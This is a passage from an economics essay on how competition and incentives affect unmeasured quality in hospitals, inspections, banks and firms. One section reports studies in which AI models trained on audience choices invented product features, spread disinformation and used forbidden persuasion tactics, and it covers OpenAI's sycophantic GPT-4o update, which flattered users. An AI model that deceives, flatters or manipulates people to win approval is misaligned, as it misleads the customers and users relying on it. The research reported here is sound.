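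Smaller budgets might also explain the worse heart treatment, even if hospitals moved no effort to waiting lists. According to Propper and colleagues, hospitals competed mainly on price, so those in competitive areas may have had less money to spend on care. Hospitals also could not keep any surplus they earned, so they had limited reason to compete. An evaluation by Julian Le Grand and colleagues found little measurable change from the reforms, because "the incentives were too weak and the constraints were too strong".

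Heart-attack deaths are also only one measure of care. An ambulance usually takes the patient to the nearest suitable hospital, so hospitals gain few patients by treating heart attacks well. They may have improved other services, where patients and buyers had more choice. Propper and colleagues acknowledge that overall quality could have risen.

### After the government fixed the prices

In 2006 the government brought competition back, but with a fixed price for almost every treatment, so hospitals could no longer win patients by charging less. Family doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least four hospitals for planned care. From 2007 a public website reported waiting times, infection rates and death rates.

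In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010) compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. They measured how concentrated each hospital's market was by adding up the squares of the hospitals' shares of patients. The total is 1 when one hospital treats everybody and 0.25 when four hospitals have equal shares. Because a good hospital may draw patients from farther away and so appear to have more competitors, they used shares predicted from characteristics such as where patients lived, rather than actual shares.

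Heart-attack patients were more likely to die in areas with more competition before the reform, and less likely to afterwards. A market that was 10 percent less concentrated had 2.46 percent fewer deaths after the reform than it would otherwise have had, a fall of about a third of a percentage point from the average death rate of 13.2 percent. Deaths from all causes fell by a smaller proportion, and costs did not rise. The reform had no detectable effect on hospital infections or on the share of patients who waited more than three months.

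Bevan and Skellern (2011) reviewed the evidence from both periods in *Does competition between hospitals improve clinical quality?* and pointed out that a national heart disease program that began in 2000 could also have reduced deaths. Gaynor and colleagues replied that deaths from other causes fell too, and that the treatment that did most to reduce heart-attack deaths had spread mainly in rural areas, where competition was weak. Allowing for the program therefore increased their estimate of the benefit of competition.

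A harder problem is that the reform let patients choose a hospital for planned operations, while these studies counted deaths among patients who mostly had no choice. Managers who competed for planned operations might have improved the whole hospital, or they might have neglected some departments to improve others. Bevan and Skellern found no significant relationship between hospitals' overall death rates in 2009–10 and the improvements that patients reported after hernia and hip operations.

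*Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* (Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani, 2020) examined the planned operations themselves, measuring how often patients returned to hospital as emergencies within 28 days of a hip replacement, knee replacement or heart bypass. It then compared how this rate changed after 2006 at hospitals with more and fewer competitors, allowing for the possibility that sicker patients had begun to choose different hospitals.

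The reform made hip and knee surgery worse where competition was stronger. It raised the share of hip patients who returned to hospital by 0.57 percentage points more at a hospital with average competition than at one with no competitors, against a pre-reform average of 5.7 percent. For knee patients the difference was 0.30 points, against an average of about 1.7 percent. Waiting times also lengthened relative to those at hospitals with less competition, and patients went home sooner. Moscelli and colleagues found no effect for bypass surgery.

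At the same time, deaths from heart attacks and broken hips fell more at hospitals with more competitors. This suggests that managers may have moved effort from planned operations to emergency care. Emergency deaths are more common, so they are easier to publicize, and prospective patients may take them as a sign of the whole hospital's quality. Comparable reports from patients on their hip and knee operations did not exist before 2009.

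This reading is consistent with all the hospital findings. Competition made heart-attack care worse when death rates were secret and better when they were public, and it made hip and knee surgery worse when patients could see little of its quality. But at about the time death rates were published, hospitals also got fixed prices and larger budgets, and some gained the right to keep their surpluses, so the studies cannot show how much publication mattered. Patients also seem to have known something about the quality of planned operations, since Moscelli and colleagues had earlier found that people were less likely to choose a hospital where more hip patients had to return.

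Their other explanation is that a fixed price encourages a hospital to improve its care only if an extra patient brings in more than their treatment costs. Moscelli and colleagues estimate that in 2009–11 hospitals lost an average of £750 on each knee replacement, £485 on each hip replacement and £370 on each bypass operation. A hospital in this position might let quality fall or waiting times grow to avoid attracting more patients. In the extended salesperson example, a loss on each extra customer would make φ, the reward for good work, negative even if customers responded to quality.

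The losses fit the results for knees better than those for hips, since the difference between hips and bypass surgery was only £115. Also, only 47 hospital sites performed bypass surgery, so a small effect there would have been harder to detect. Both explanations may be partly right. Moscelli and colleagues point out that the gain in emergency care may have been worth more than the harm to hip and knee patients, so their findings do not show that the reform was a mistake.

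English patients responded to quality after the reform. The share who went to their nearest hospital for a hip or knee replacement fell from just under 70 percent to about 46 percent, and better hospitals gained more patients. But for hip replacements and bypass surgery, a 10 percent improvement in quality increased the number of patients by only about 1 percent. A firm whose customers respond this weakly would recover little of what it gave up in measured results.

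### When customers prefer worse work

Better information helps only if customers want the quality that the firm is tempted to neglect. In a vehicle emissions test, the car's owner usually wants it to pass, while a strict test mainly benefits other people, who breathe cleaner air. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 competing private facilities to see how competition affected inspectors' leniency.

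Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. An honest facility therefore loses business, and loses more when customers have alternatives. Bennett and colleagues argue that the temptation to be lenient is greatest where rules limit price competition, because facilities that cannot cut prices can still attract customers with easier tests. Habte and Holm (2022) also found that competition made vehicle inspectors more lenient.

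The emissions study compares facilities in different markets, so its main result is an association. Areas with many facilities may differ in other ways, such as the age of the cars. The finding that customers leave a facility after it fails their cars directly supports the proposed mechanism.

In this market, fixed prices and well-informed customers make quality worse, whereas in Wolitzky's model they should improve it. Customers can see whether their car has passed, and they reward the facility for passing it. In the extended example, φ would be negative for a strict inspection, so the firm would lose money on the unmeasured task even if it did it perfectly and everyone knew.

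Competition does not always encourage misconduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) describes a study that found less misconduct among firms in more competitive markets. Firms that broke the rules went on to do worse against their competitors, but the effect was statistically significant only where competition was strong. Firms under competitive pressure also tended to spend more on safety, have lower injury rates and include environmental and social goals in executives' pay.

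The two sets of findings are compatible if customers react differently to different kinds of misconduct. A customer who learns that a company has unsafe factories may buy elsewhere, which is easier when there are many sellers. A driver who learns that a garage passes cars that pollute too much may go there on purpose. How firms compete also matters. In a theoretical model, Thanassoulis (2022) shows that a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the firms respond to new competitors by specializing. A firm that specialized in customers who value careful advice would have less to fear from a rival that pays its salespeople higher commissions.

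## What happens when AI systems are trained to win customers?

A firm can train an AI system directly on customers' choices. If the score counts only those choices, a false claim that wins a sale scores as high as a true one. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested whether such training makes models less honest. The title refers to an essay in which the god Moloch stands for competition that makes everyone sacrifice something they value.

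### Training on a simulated audience

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model read an Amazon description of an electronic product and wrote a one-paragraph pitch. In the other two tasks, it wrote a campaign speech from a candidate's biography and a social media post about a news article. Every prompt included an instruction to stay faithful to the source.

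A third model, GPT-4o-mini, played an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, wrote down its thoughts and then chose one of the messages.

The researchers trained the models on these choices in two ways, neither of which scored the messages for honesty. In rejection fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In text feedback, it also learns to predict the audience's comments, which may show why one message did better.

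Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training had made no difference.

| Win rate against the untrained model | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50.1% | 50.5% | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Elections | 52.4% | 53.0% | 54.2% | 54.9% |
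| Social media | 55.4% | 57.5% | 52.8% | 52.4% |

The abstract describes the best sales result as a 6.3 percent increase in sales, but the figure is percentage points above 50. Every simulated customer had to buy one of two products, so total sales could not rise. In the extended salesperson example, this would be a market where every extra sale comes from a rival.

### How much dishonesty increased

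Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for five kinds of harm. The table gives the share of messages in which it found each one.

| Harm | Model | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
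| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The harms increased in every case except Llama's social media posts, where disinformation fell even though the posts became more popular. Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. Misrepresentation in Qwen's pitches rose by 57 or 40 percent, depending on the method, but only from 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15 or 13. Chance could easily produce such a difference. The clearest increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where text feedback raised the number with disinformation from about 17 to 49.

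The abstract also pairs figures from different models or training methods. It reports a 6.3 percent gain in sales alongside a 14.0 percent rise in deception, but Llama made that gain with rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by only 5.7 percent. The 14.0 percent rise came from text feedback and amounts to about three more deceptive pitches in 1,024. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populist language come from Qwen. The social media figures all come from the same model and method.

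The disinformation test checked only whether a message contained a number that was not in the source. It could catch a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but not a false statement without numbers. The sales test was broader and covered any unfair or deceptive practice. In one example, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that was not in the product description.

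The harms depend partly on the audience. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, misrepresentation and populist language again rose, by 18 and 19 percent on average. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly.

### Did dishonesty win the customers?

El and Zou tested whether real people agreed with the simulated customers by showing 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products. One pitch in each pair came from the original Llama model and the other from the version trained with text feedback. People chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2 percent, close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The significance test overstates the certainty of this result because it treats all 925 choices as independent, although the same people judged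 many pairs.

GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6 percent of the trained Llama model's pitches. Even if those pitches won every contest instead of half, they would account for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain in win rate. So unless GPT-4o missed most of the deception, the model won mainly by writing more appealing pitches, and the raters' preference does not show that they liked being misled. A firm that removed the misleading pitches might lose very few sales.

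The experiment supports the claim that training on an audience's choices can erode honesty when the score doesn't measure it, even if the prompt includes an instruction to be truthful. El and Zou also warn of a "race to the bottom", which they did not test. In their experiment, no firm responds to another firm's actions, and no model receives weaker training for comparison. The results therefore cannot show whether a firm that limited its optimization pressure would lose customers to one that did not.

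Real customers might also teach a model different habits than simulated ones do. According to *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), when a sales agent pressed for a decision, real customers resisted 18.9 percent of the time and simulated ones 10.7 percent. An agent trained on the simulated customers would learn to apply more pressure than real ones accept. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites similar evidence that simulated readers overstate the effect of rewriting headlines. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may know enough to penalize invented claims.

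### Adding honesty to the score

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the score includes honesty. The models played prosecutors in historical trials at London's Old Bailey and had three turns to persuade a simulated juror to convict. Each case had a fixed list of evidence, so a grader could check the prosecutor's claims against it.

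At first the score depended almost entirely on how far the juror's belief in guilt moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a skeptical juror, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of two Qwen models and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

The researchers then subtracted a penalty for each of eleven forbidden tactics, such as false information, misrepresentation and threats. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the new score was

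score = change in the juror's belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden tactics used

This training reduced the use of forbidden tactics by 57 percent in the smaller model and 55 percent in the larger. But persuasiveness now improved by only about 27 and 26 percent, whereas training on persuasion alone had improved it by about 75 and 130 percent. (The comparison is rough, because the penalized models also had a prompt that explained the tactics.)

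This loss arose partly because the models had learned too few good honest arguments. When the larger model was first trained on honest examples from a stronger model, its persuasiveness improved by 48.5 percent and its use of forbidden tactics still fell by 60.5 percent. Coercive tactics were easier to reduce than false or distorted claims.

Remedies that left the score unchanged worked less well. Instructions and honest examples helped at first, but the models returned to forbidden tactics as training on persuasion continued. Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognize invented claims, which they learned to do almost perfectly, but the models still used about as many forbidden tactics as before.

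A firm that adds such a penalty may therefore have a less persuasive sales agent than a rival that does not. But Wei and colleagues did not have the two kinds of model compete. Each trial was also independent, so a dishonest prosecutor did not lose jurors' trust in later trials, while a dishonest firm may lose its customers' trust.

Commercial rewards do not always make a model less honest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), rewards that favored the business caused no clear increase in deception, which already occurred 51 percent of the time. This may be because the training was limited in scale. One form of training for honesty lowered the rate to 40 percent.

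### What happens when AI sellers compete

Several experiments in 2026 had AI sellers compete with each other. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had AI merchants write listings for products from real catalogs. Under competitive pressure, 63 to 80 percent of the features the merchants added to their listings were false, even though they had been told to be honest. They invented few features when their product was distinctive, but many when rivals sold the same thing.

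A marketplace usually cannot check such claims, but it does receive complaints. Yang and colleagues therefore lowered a merchant's rating by

c(1 + λr) × (complaint rate − τ)

whenever the complaint rate exceeded τ, an allowance for mistaken complaints against honest merchants. Here r is the merchant's current rating, from 0 to 1, and c sets the general severity. The term λ makes the penalty harsher for highly rated merchants, because their customers are less suspicious and complain less often when misled.

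A lower rating reduced a merchant's sales, but that penalty alone hardly changed what the merchants wrote. They became more honest when a fall in their rating also triggered a lasting reminder to reconsider the possible causes. For the two models that had invented the most, false features then fell to 20 and 16 percent of the features they added. Yang and colleagues prompted these models rather than training them, so a system trained on long-run sales might respond to the penalty without a reminder.

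In Ying, Dai and colleagues' *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents bid for contracts, studied the outcome and revised their strategies once. When GPT-5 was given no instruction about deception, its win rate rose from 6 to 48 percent, and the share of its turns that included deception rose from 64 to 78 percent. Some agents told to revise their strategies honestly also did very well, and one won every contract. But about 40 percent of these agents' turns were still deceptive, so the result is weak evidence that honest bidders can compete.

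When all sellers exaggerate, their claims may stop helping buyers choose. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers told only to compete exaggerated what their software tools could do. With one model, they exaggerated so much that buyers ended up choosing tools by their position in the list.

Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, come closest to testing what happens to a firm that holds back. They studied how AI models recommend skincare brands when the brands tailor their marketing to those models. Once every brand used the same strategy, a brand's payoff fell from 0.802 to 0.007 on the researchers' scale. Brands that did not take part received no recommendations.

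A firm with weak incentives should fear this pattern, because it loses everything if it holds back, yet almost no firm benefits when all of them compete this way. But the buyer was an AI model that read text and had no experience of using the product. Customer ratings also affected its choices. When all products had the same specifications, an advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough for a competitor to end a famous brand's dominance.

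### The ChatGPT update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it was sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The updated GPT-4o model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began restoring the previous version three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training uses several reward signals, and their relative weights shape the model's behavior. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably strengthened the shift toward sycophancy, much as Wang and Huang's model would predict.

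The checks before release had the same weakness as the training. Users in a small trial liked the new version and it did well on automated tests, but none of those tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

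OpenAI kept using user ratings but began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if the metrics looked good and the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. These changes resemble two of the remedies for employers: adding a measure and judging the job as a whole.

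This explanation is the company's own early assessment, in which it did not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes or mention pressure from competitors. The case still shows how a firm can make its product worse by following what customers like in a short trial, much as vehicle inspectors make their tests worse when they are lenient to please drivers.

### Results from firms that use AI in sales and service

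Meta trained a model to rewrite advertisers' text on Facebook, scoring its output by how often people were predicted to click on the ad. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-week test with 34,849 advertisers in 2024. The click rate was about 3.3 percent with this model, compared with about 3.1 percent with a model trained to imitate good ads.

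Advertisers want purchases, but purchases are so rare that they give a much noisier signal than clicks. Meta therefore accepted clicks as a more distorted but less noisy measure. It also limited the optimization by penalizing long texts and departures from the starting model, and advertisers decided which versions to publish. The main results cover clicks and the number of ad versions, so they do not show whether the ads became less accurate.

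A trial of a sales agent called Javo did track some of the possible harms. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports that Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0 percent on websites that offered the agent to a random selection of visitors. The whole trial covered 100 sites and 14.8 million visitors. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance.

Javo's training rewarded replies that moved a customer toward a purchase, but it also included 34,000 examples that taught the model to respect constraints, such as making no claims that weren't in the catalog. A filter checked prices, discounts and statements about store policy before customers saw them. This is encouraging evidence that a firm can raise sales while protecting honesty. However, Tannenbaum works for the company that sells Javo, and the field trial had no version without the constraints,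 so it cannot show how much the constraints reduced sales.

An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes a test with 44,614 online shoppers who asked for help before buying. Some reached an AI chatbot, and the others received an automatic reply that no customer service was available. According to Tannenbaum, the chatbot raised sales by 16.3 percent without worsening return rates or customer ratings. Because the other shoppers got no help, the experiment provides little evidence about how a pushy chatbot would compare with a restrained one.

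The results were less favorable in customer service. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 service workers and 680,676 chats on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. In one group, an AI agent handled routine chats under the workers' supervision. Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem, but they rated the routine chats substantially lower.

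The experiment did not vary how strongly Alibaba trained the AI agent to raise a score, so it does not test the effect of optimization pressure. Routine chats made up less than a tenth of the total, and overall service quality did not change much. The workers also gave more attention to the chats the AI could not handle.

Workers rescued chats well when the AI couldn't solve a problem, but made less effort when the customer was already frustrated. Their pay may have contributed to this, because they earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone but only a fixed payment per chat on the routine ones they rescued. Pay cannot explain the whole pattern, though, because they worked harder on technical problems than with angry customers but earned no more for them.

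## What allows a firm to keep weak incentives when its rivals do not?

A firm with weak incentives loses business now in return for benefits that may come years later or go to somebody else. It can survive among rivals with stronger incentives if it eventually recovers those benefits or can afford to wait for them. It can also survive if its legal form leaves managers little to gain from neglecting unmeasured work, or if it attracts people who do such work without a reward. If none of these conditions holds, a government can impose the same limit on incentives at every firm.

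### Getting the value back later

Customers can judge some unmeasured work after a while. A customer who received good advice, for example, finds that the product suits them and comes back. Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler showed in 1981 how this repeat business can keep a firm honest. The firm maintains quality as long as the profit it expects from returning customers exceeds what it would save by cheating them once. Customers therefore have to pay somewhat more than good work costs, because a firm that makes no profit on returning customers loses nothing when they leave.

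The length of the wait strongly affects the best commission. Suppose the salesperson's advice repays the firm in full, but only after seven years. A firm that discounts future money at 10 percent a year counts the advice at about half its value, so its best commission rises from 0.5 to 0.74. A firm that discounts at 3 percent counts it at 81 percent, so its best commission rises to 0.59.

Some of the best evidence comes from restaurant kitchens, because diners cannot see how clean they are. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives for Restaurant Hygiene*, studied inspections in Los Angeles. Chain restaurants had stronger incentives to keep clean, and so did independent restaurants in areas with more repeat customers. Franchised restaurants tended to rely on the chain's reputation without doing their share to protect it. Hygiene improved significantly when restaurants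 had to post their grades, so reputation alone had not been enough.

Repeat business works less well when customers cannot judge the work even afterwards. A driver who has paid for an unnecessary part, for example, usually never finds out. The economist Henry Schneider took a car with known defects to garages, sometimes posing as a likely regular customer and sometimes as someone about to leave town. He found little sign that the prospect of repeat business led to better repairs.

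A warranty makes the firm pay for its own defects, and liability makes it pay for harm to others. Both require somebody to show that the work was bad. This is easy when a windshield leaks, but hard for financial advice, because a poor investment may just have been unlucky. Liability is also a weaker incentive when the possible harm exceeds what the firm owns. A company worth $1 billion that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of damage faces an expected loss of $10 million, although the expected damage is $100 million.

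Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through lack of reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety legislation, but he does not think liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points, though he disagrees with Amodei about much else.

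### Market power and patient owners

A firm whose customers cannot easily leave loses fewer of them when a rival pushes sales harder. An employer with little competition for staff can also keep its reward rates low, and Bénabou and Tirole show that it may set them too low. But customers who cannot leave also cannot punish bad advice, so market power reduces both the pressure to neglect good work and the reward for doing it.

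Protection from competition can make managers less demanding. In the 1980s many American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, found that protected companies then paid higher wages and opened and closed fewer plants, while their productivity and profits fell. A firm with market power can keep weak incentives whether or not they suit the work.

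Market power that protects firms against rivals in their own industry can also disappear when competitors arrive from another. Bénabou and Tirole quote Mihir Desai's account of how American investment banks, used to attracting the most talented people in finance, began losing them to hedge funds and private equity firms that paid more. The banks responded partly by expanding their own trading and investing, which grew from less than 20 percent of revenue at the major banks in 1998 to 45 percent in 2006. Some trading desks began to give traders a share of the profits, as hedge funds did.

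Patient owners can help a firm without market power keep weak incentives, because they put more weight on later profits. Many managers believe their owners are not patient. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 American financial executives for a 2005 paper. To meet an earnings target, about 80 percent said they would cut spending on areas such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55 percent said they would delay a new project even if that sacrificed a little value. The choices were hypothetical, but it is hard to see why executives would exaggerate their willingness to harm their own companies.

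### How long it took Wells Fargo to drop its sales goals

Patient owners can still fail to protect unmeasured work if they see only the measured results. Wells Fargo's largest shareholder in 2016 was Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway, which was famous for its patience and had held shares for more than two decades. The bank regularly told investors how many products its average retail household had, and its slogan called for eight. Accounts that customers had not asked for raised that figure just as requested ones did.

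In 2004, the bank's internal investigators wrote a memo about employees who cheated to meet sales goals, according to a report that the bank's independent directors published in 2017. The investigators counted 63 cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. They observed that employees who feared losing their jobs had an incentive to cheat, and recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating the goals.

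The goals remained for another twelve years. The *Los Angeles Times* described the pressure on branch employees in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in May 2015. On September 8, 2016, the bank agreed to pay the $185 million in penalties. Five days later it announced that it would end product sales goals in its retail branches at the start of 2017, and it soon moved the date up to October 1, 2016.

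The gains from the sales goals appeared every quarter, but most of the penalties came after the bank had abandoned the goals. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its existing size, a restriction that lasted until 2025. In 2020 the bank paid another $3 billion to settle federal investigations. A manager who had weakened the goals in 2005 would have reported lower sales for a decade before anyone could see the benefit, and might have left the bank before getting credit for it.

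Customers did not force the change, probably because many did not know about the false accounts. They responded strongly once they knew. Wells Fargo opened 44 percent fewer checking accounts in October 2016 than a year earlier, although some of the fall must be due to the end of the sales goals and of the false accounts they had produced. The case is better evidence of how slowly the harm from strong incentives can appear than of pressure from rivals, since the directors mainly blamed the bank's own sales culture and decentralized management in their report.

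### Limiting what owners can take out

A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners. In *Not-for-profit Entrepreneurs* (2001), Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer argued that even a selfish founder might choose this form because it makes a promise of quality more believable. The founder can still enjoy a surplus through a pleasant office or a lighter workload, but values these less than cash and so has less to gain by cutting quality after customers have paid.

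A small example shows how this works. Suppose that customers pay a price P in advance. Quality q then costs q²/2 to provide, and the founder values each unit of it at 0.5 for its own sake. If a dollar of surplus is worth d to the founder, they choose q to maximize

d(P − q²/2) + 0.5q

which gives q = 0.5/d. The founder of an ordinary firm, for whom d is 1, provides 0.5 units of quality. If the founder of a nonprofit gets only 50 cents' worth of benefit from each dollar, they provide 1 unit. If customers foresee this and pay 1 for each unit, the founder ends up with 0.75 in the nonprofit and 0.625 in the ordinary firm. Giving up the right to the profits leaves the founder better off.

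Nonprofit status can only strengthen a concern for quality that the founder already has. A founder who did not care about quality at all would provide none, whether the firm was nonprofit or for-profit. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument also depends on customers knowing which form a firm has and being willing to pay for it.

Nursing homes fit the theory well because frail residents often cannot judge their care or move elsewhere. Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared the quality of nonprofit and for-profit homes. All statistically significant differences favored nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The rest had mixed or insignificant results. The studies are observational, and the two kinds of home may attract different residents.

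The evidence on hospitals is less encouraging. Mark Duggan studied a change in California that made treating certain poor patients much more profitable, and found that private nonprofit hospitals responded as strongly as for-profit ones. In a later paper, *Hospital Market Structure and the Behavior of Not-for-Profit Hospitals* (2002), he found that nonprofit hospitals responded significantly more if many nearby hospitals were for-profit. Competition with for-profit hospitals seems to have made nonprofits behave more like them, even though a firm most needs the protection of its legal form when it faces such competition.

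Some AI companies have unusual legal forms too. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a public purpose against shareholders' returns. But it can still pay its profits to its owners, so Glaeser and Shleifer's mechanism does not apply.

### Attracting people who care about the work

In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005), Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak studied workers, such as doctors, teachers and researchers, who care about an organization's mission. If these workers find an employer whose mission they share, they work hard without large bonuses. Organizations that use less incentive pay may then be more productive because their workers are more motivated, as Besley and Ghatak explain in *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (2016).

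In the salesperson example, hiring better-motivated people can make up for what a firm loses by keeping weak incentives. Against a rival that pays the full commission, a firm that kept its rate at 0.5 gained 0.333, counting the salesperson's gain, and would have gained 0.5 by matching the rival. If the firm can hire people who value each unit of advice at 0.75 instead of 0.5, it gains 0.5 without raising its rate, as much as it would have gained by matching the rival with ordinary staff. But it could gain 0.667 by paying these same people the full rate, so it still has a reason to strengthen its incentives.

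Evidence is mixed on whether weaker financial rewards attract more socially motivated people. Erika Deserranno (2019) studied an organization recruiting village health promoters in Uganda and found that leading candidates to expect higher earnings made them more likely to apply, but discouraged the most socially motivated people, who would have stayed longer and performed better. In an experiment in Zambia by Nava Ashraf, Oriana Bandiera and Scott Lee (2020), advertising a health job's career prospects attracted less socially motivated applicants on average, but the people the government hired were more able and just as motivated, and child malnutrition fell by 25 percent in the areas they served. An employer that can select well among applicants may not need low rewards to find motivated staff.

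Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes this kind of competition for AI researchers. Many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice at the company. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. If this is right, competition for workers can encourage good conduct as well as larger bonuses.

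This is a chief executive's account of their own company, and it does not specify which practices spread or how far rivals changed. Mowshowitz points out that job candidates at Anthropic may praise its practices to show that they fit in, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits care about those practices.

In Besley and Ghatak's later model, too, this condition fails because employers cannot see who is motivated. Each firm needs two workers and produces nothing unless both make an effort. Motivated workers enjoy the work and dislike being paid by results, so a firm that trusts them with a fixed wage offers something its rivals do not. But selfish workers also like a fixed wage, because they can collect it and do nothing. Besley and Ghatak show that in a competitive market, motivated workers cannot all end up in firms that employ only motivated workers.

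Bénabou and Tirole found competition harmless when workers differ only in how much they care, but in their model each worker produces alone. In a team, one person who does nothing can spoil the others' work. Hospital wards and research groups are closer to teams, so their employers need to learn about people's motives from more than their willingness to accept a fixed wage.

### The European cap on bankers' bonuses

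A rule that limits every firm's incentives removes the fear that rivals will take the best staff. In theory, a cap can restore efficient effort as long as firms do not find worse ways to attract talent. According to Bénabou and Tirole, much depends on whether the regulator can tell incentive pay from fixed pay.

From 2014 the European Union limited bankers' bonuses to the size of their fixed pay, or to twice that amount if shareholders approved. The cap covered staff whose work could significantly affect a bank's risks, including those European banks employed abroad. Other rules required banks to defer part of each bonus for several years and pay part of it in shares or similar instruments.

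The cap limited the ratio of bonus to salary, not the reward rate. In the salesperson example with hidden talent, competition gave talented salespeople a salary of 0.375 and a commission of 0.625. The commission is 167 percent of the salary, so the contract would exceed the basic limit but not the higher limit allowed with shareholder approval. Shareholders could therefore have approved the contract unchanged, even though its reward rate was 0.75 and the efficient rate was 0.5.

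Banks adjusted quickly. The European Banking Authority reported that the average bonus for bankers who earned at least €1 million fell from 317 percent of fixed pay in 2013 to 127 percent in 2014. The number of bankers earning that much rose from 3,178 to 3,865, partly because the pound strengthened against the euro. Many banks introduced "role-based allowances", which they counted as fixed pay but could often change or withdraw at their discretion. In October 2014 the authority found allowances of this kind at 39 institutions and concluded that most of them did not qualify as fixed pay.

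In *Compensation Regulation in Banking*, Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks made up for executives' lost bonuses with higher fixed pay. More executives left after the cap, but the increase came from chief executives of poorly performing banks, so there was no general loss of talent. They found no reduction in the risks banks took, though they describe this evidence as only suggestive.

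British regulators had opposed the bonus cap because fixed pay is harder to cut after a bad year and impossible to take back if a deal later goes wrong. They removed it on October 31, 2023, arguing that the cap had raised fixed pay and made it harder for London to attract staff from financial centers without one. They kept the rules on deferring bonuses. In 2024 Goldman Sachs allowed bonuses of up to 25 times fixed pay for its senior staff in Britain, and JPMorgan up to ten times. The study on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that the rise in variable pay did not lift British banks' share values.

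The cap's effect on the form of pay is much clearer than its effect on behavior. It did not cover hedge funds or most of the American banks' staff in New York, although these firms competed for some of the same people. The studies measured bank risk and staff turnover, not neglected work such as careful advice to customers, so they do not show whether the cap moved any effort back toward that work.

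### AI developers that held back

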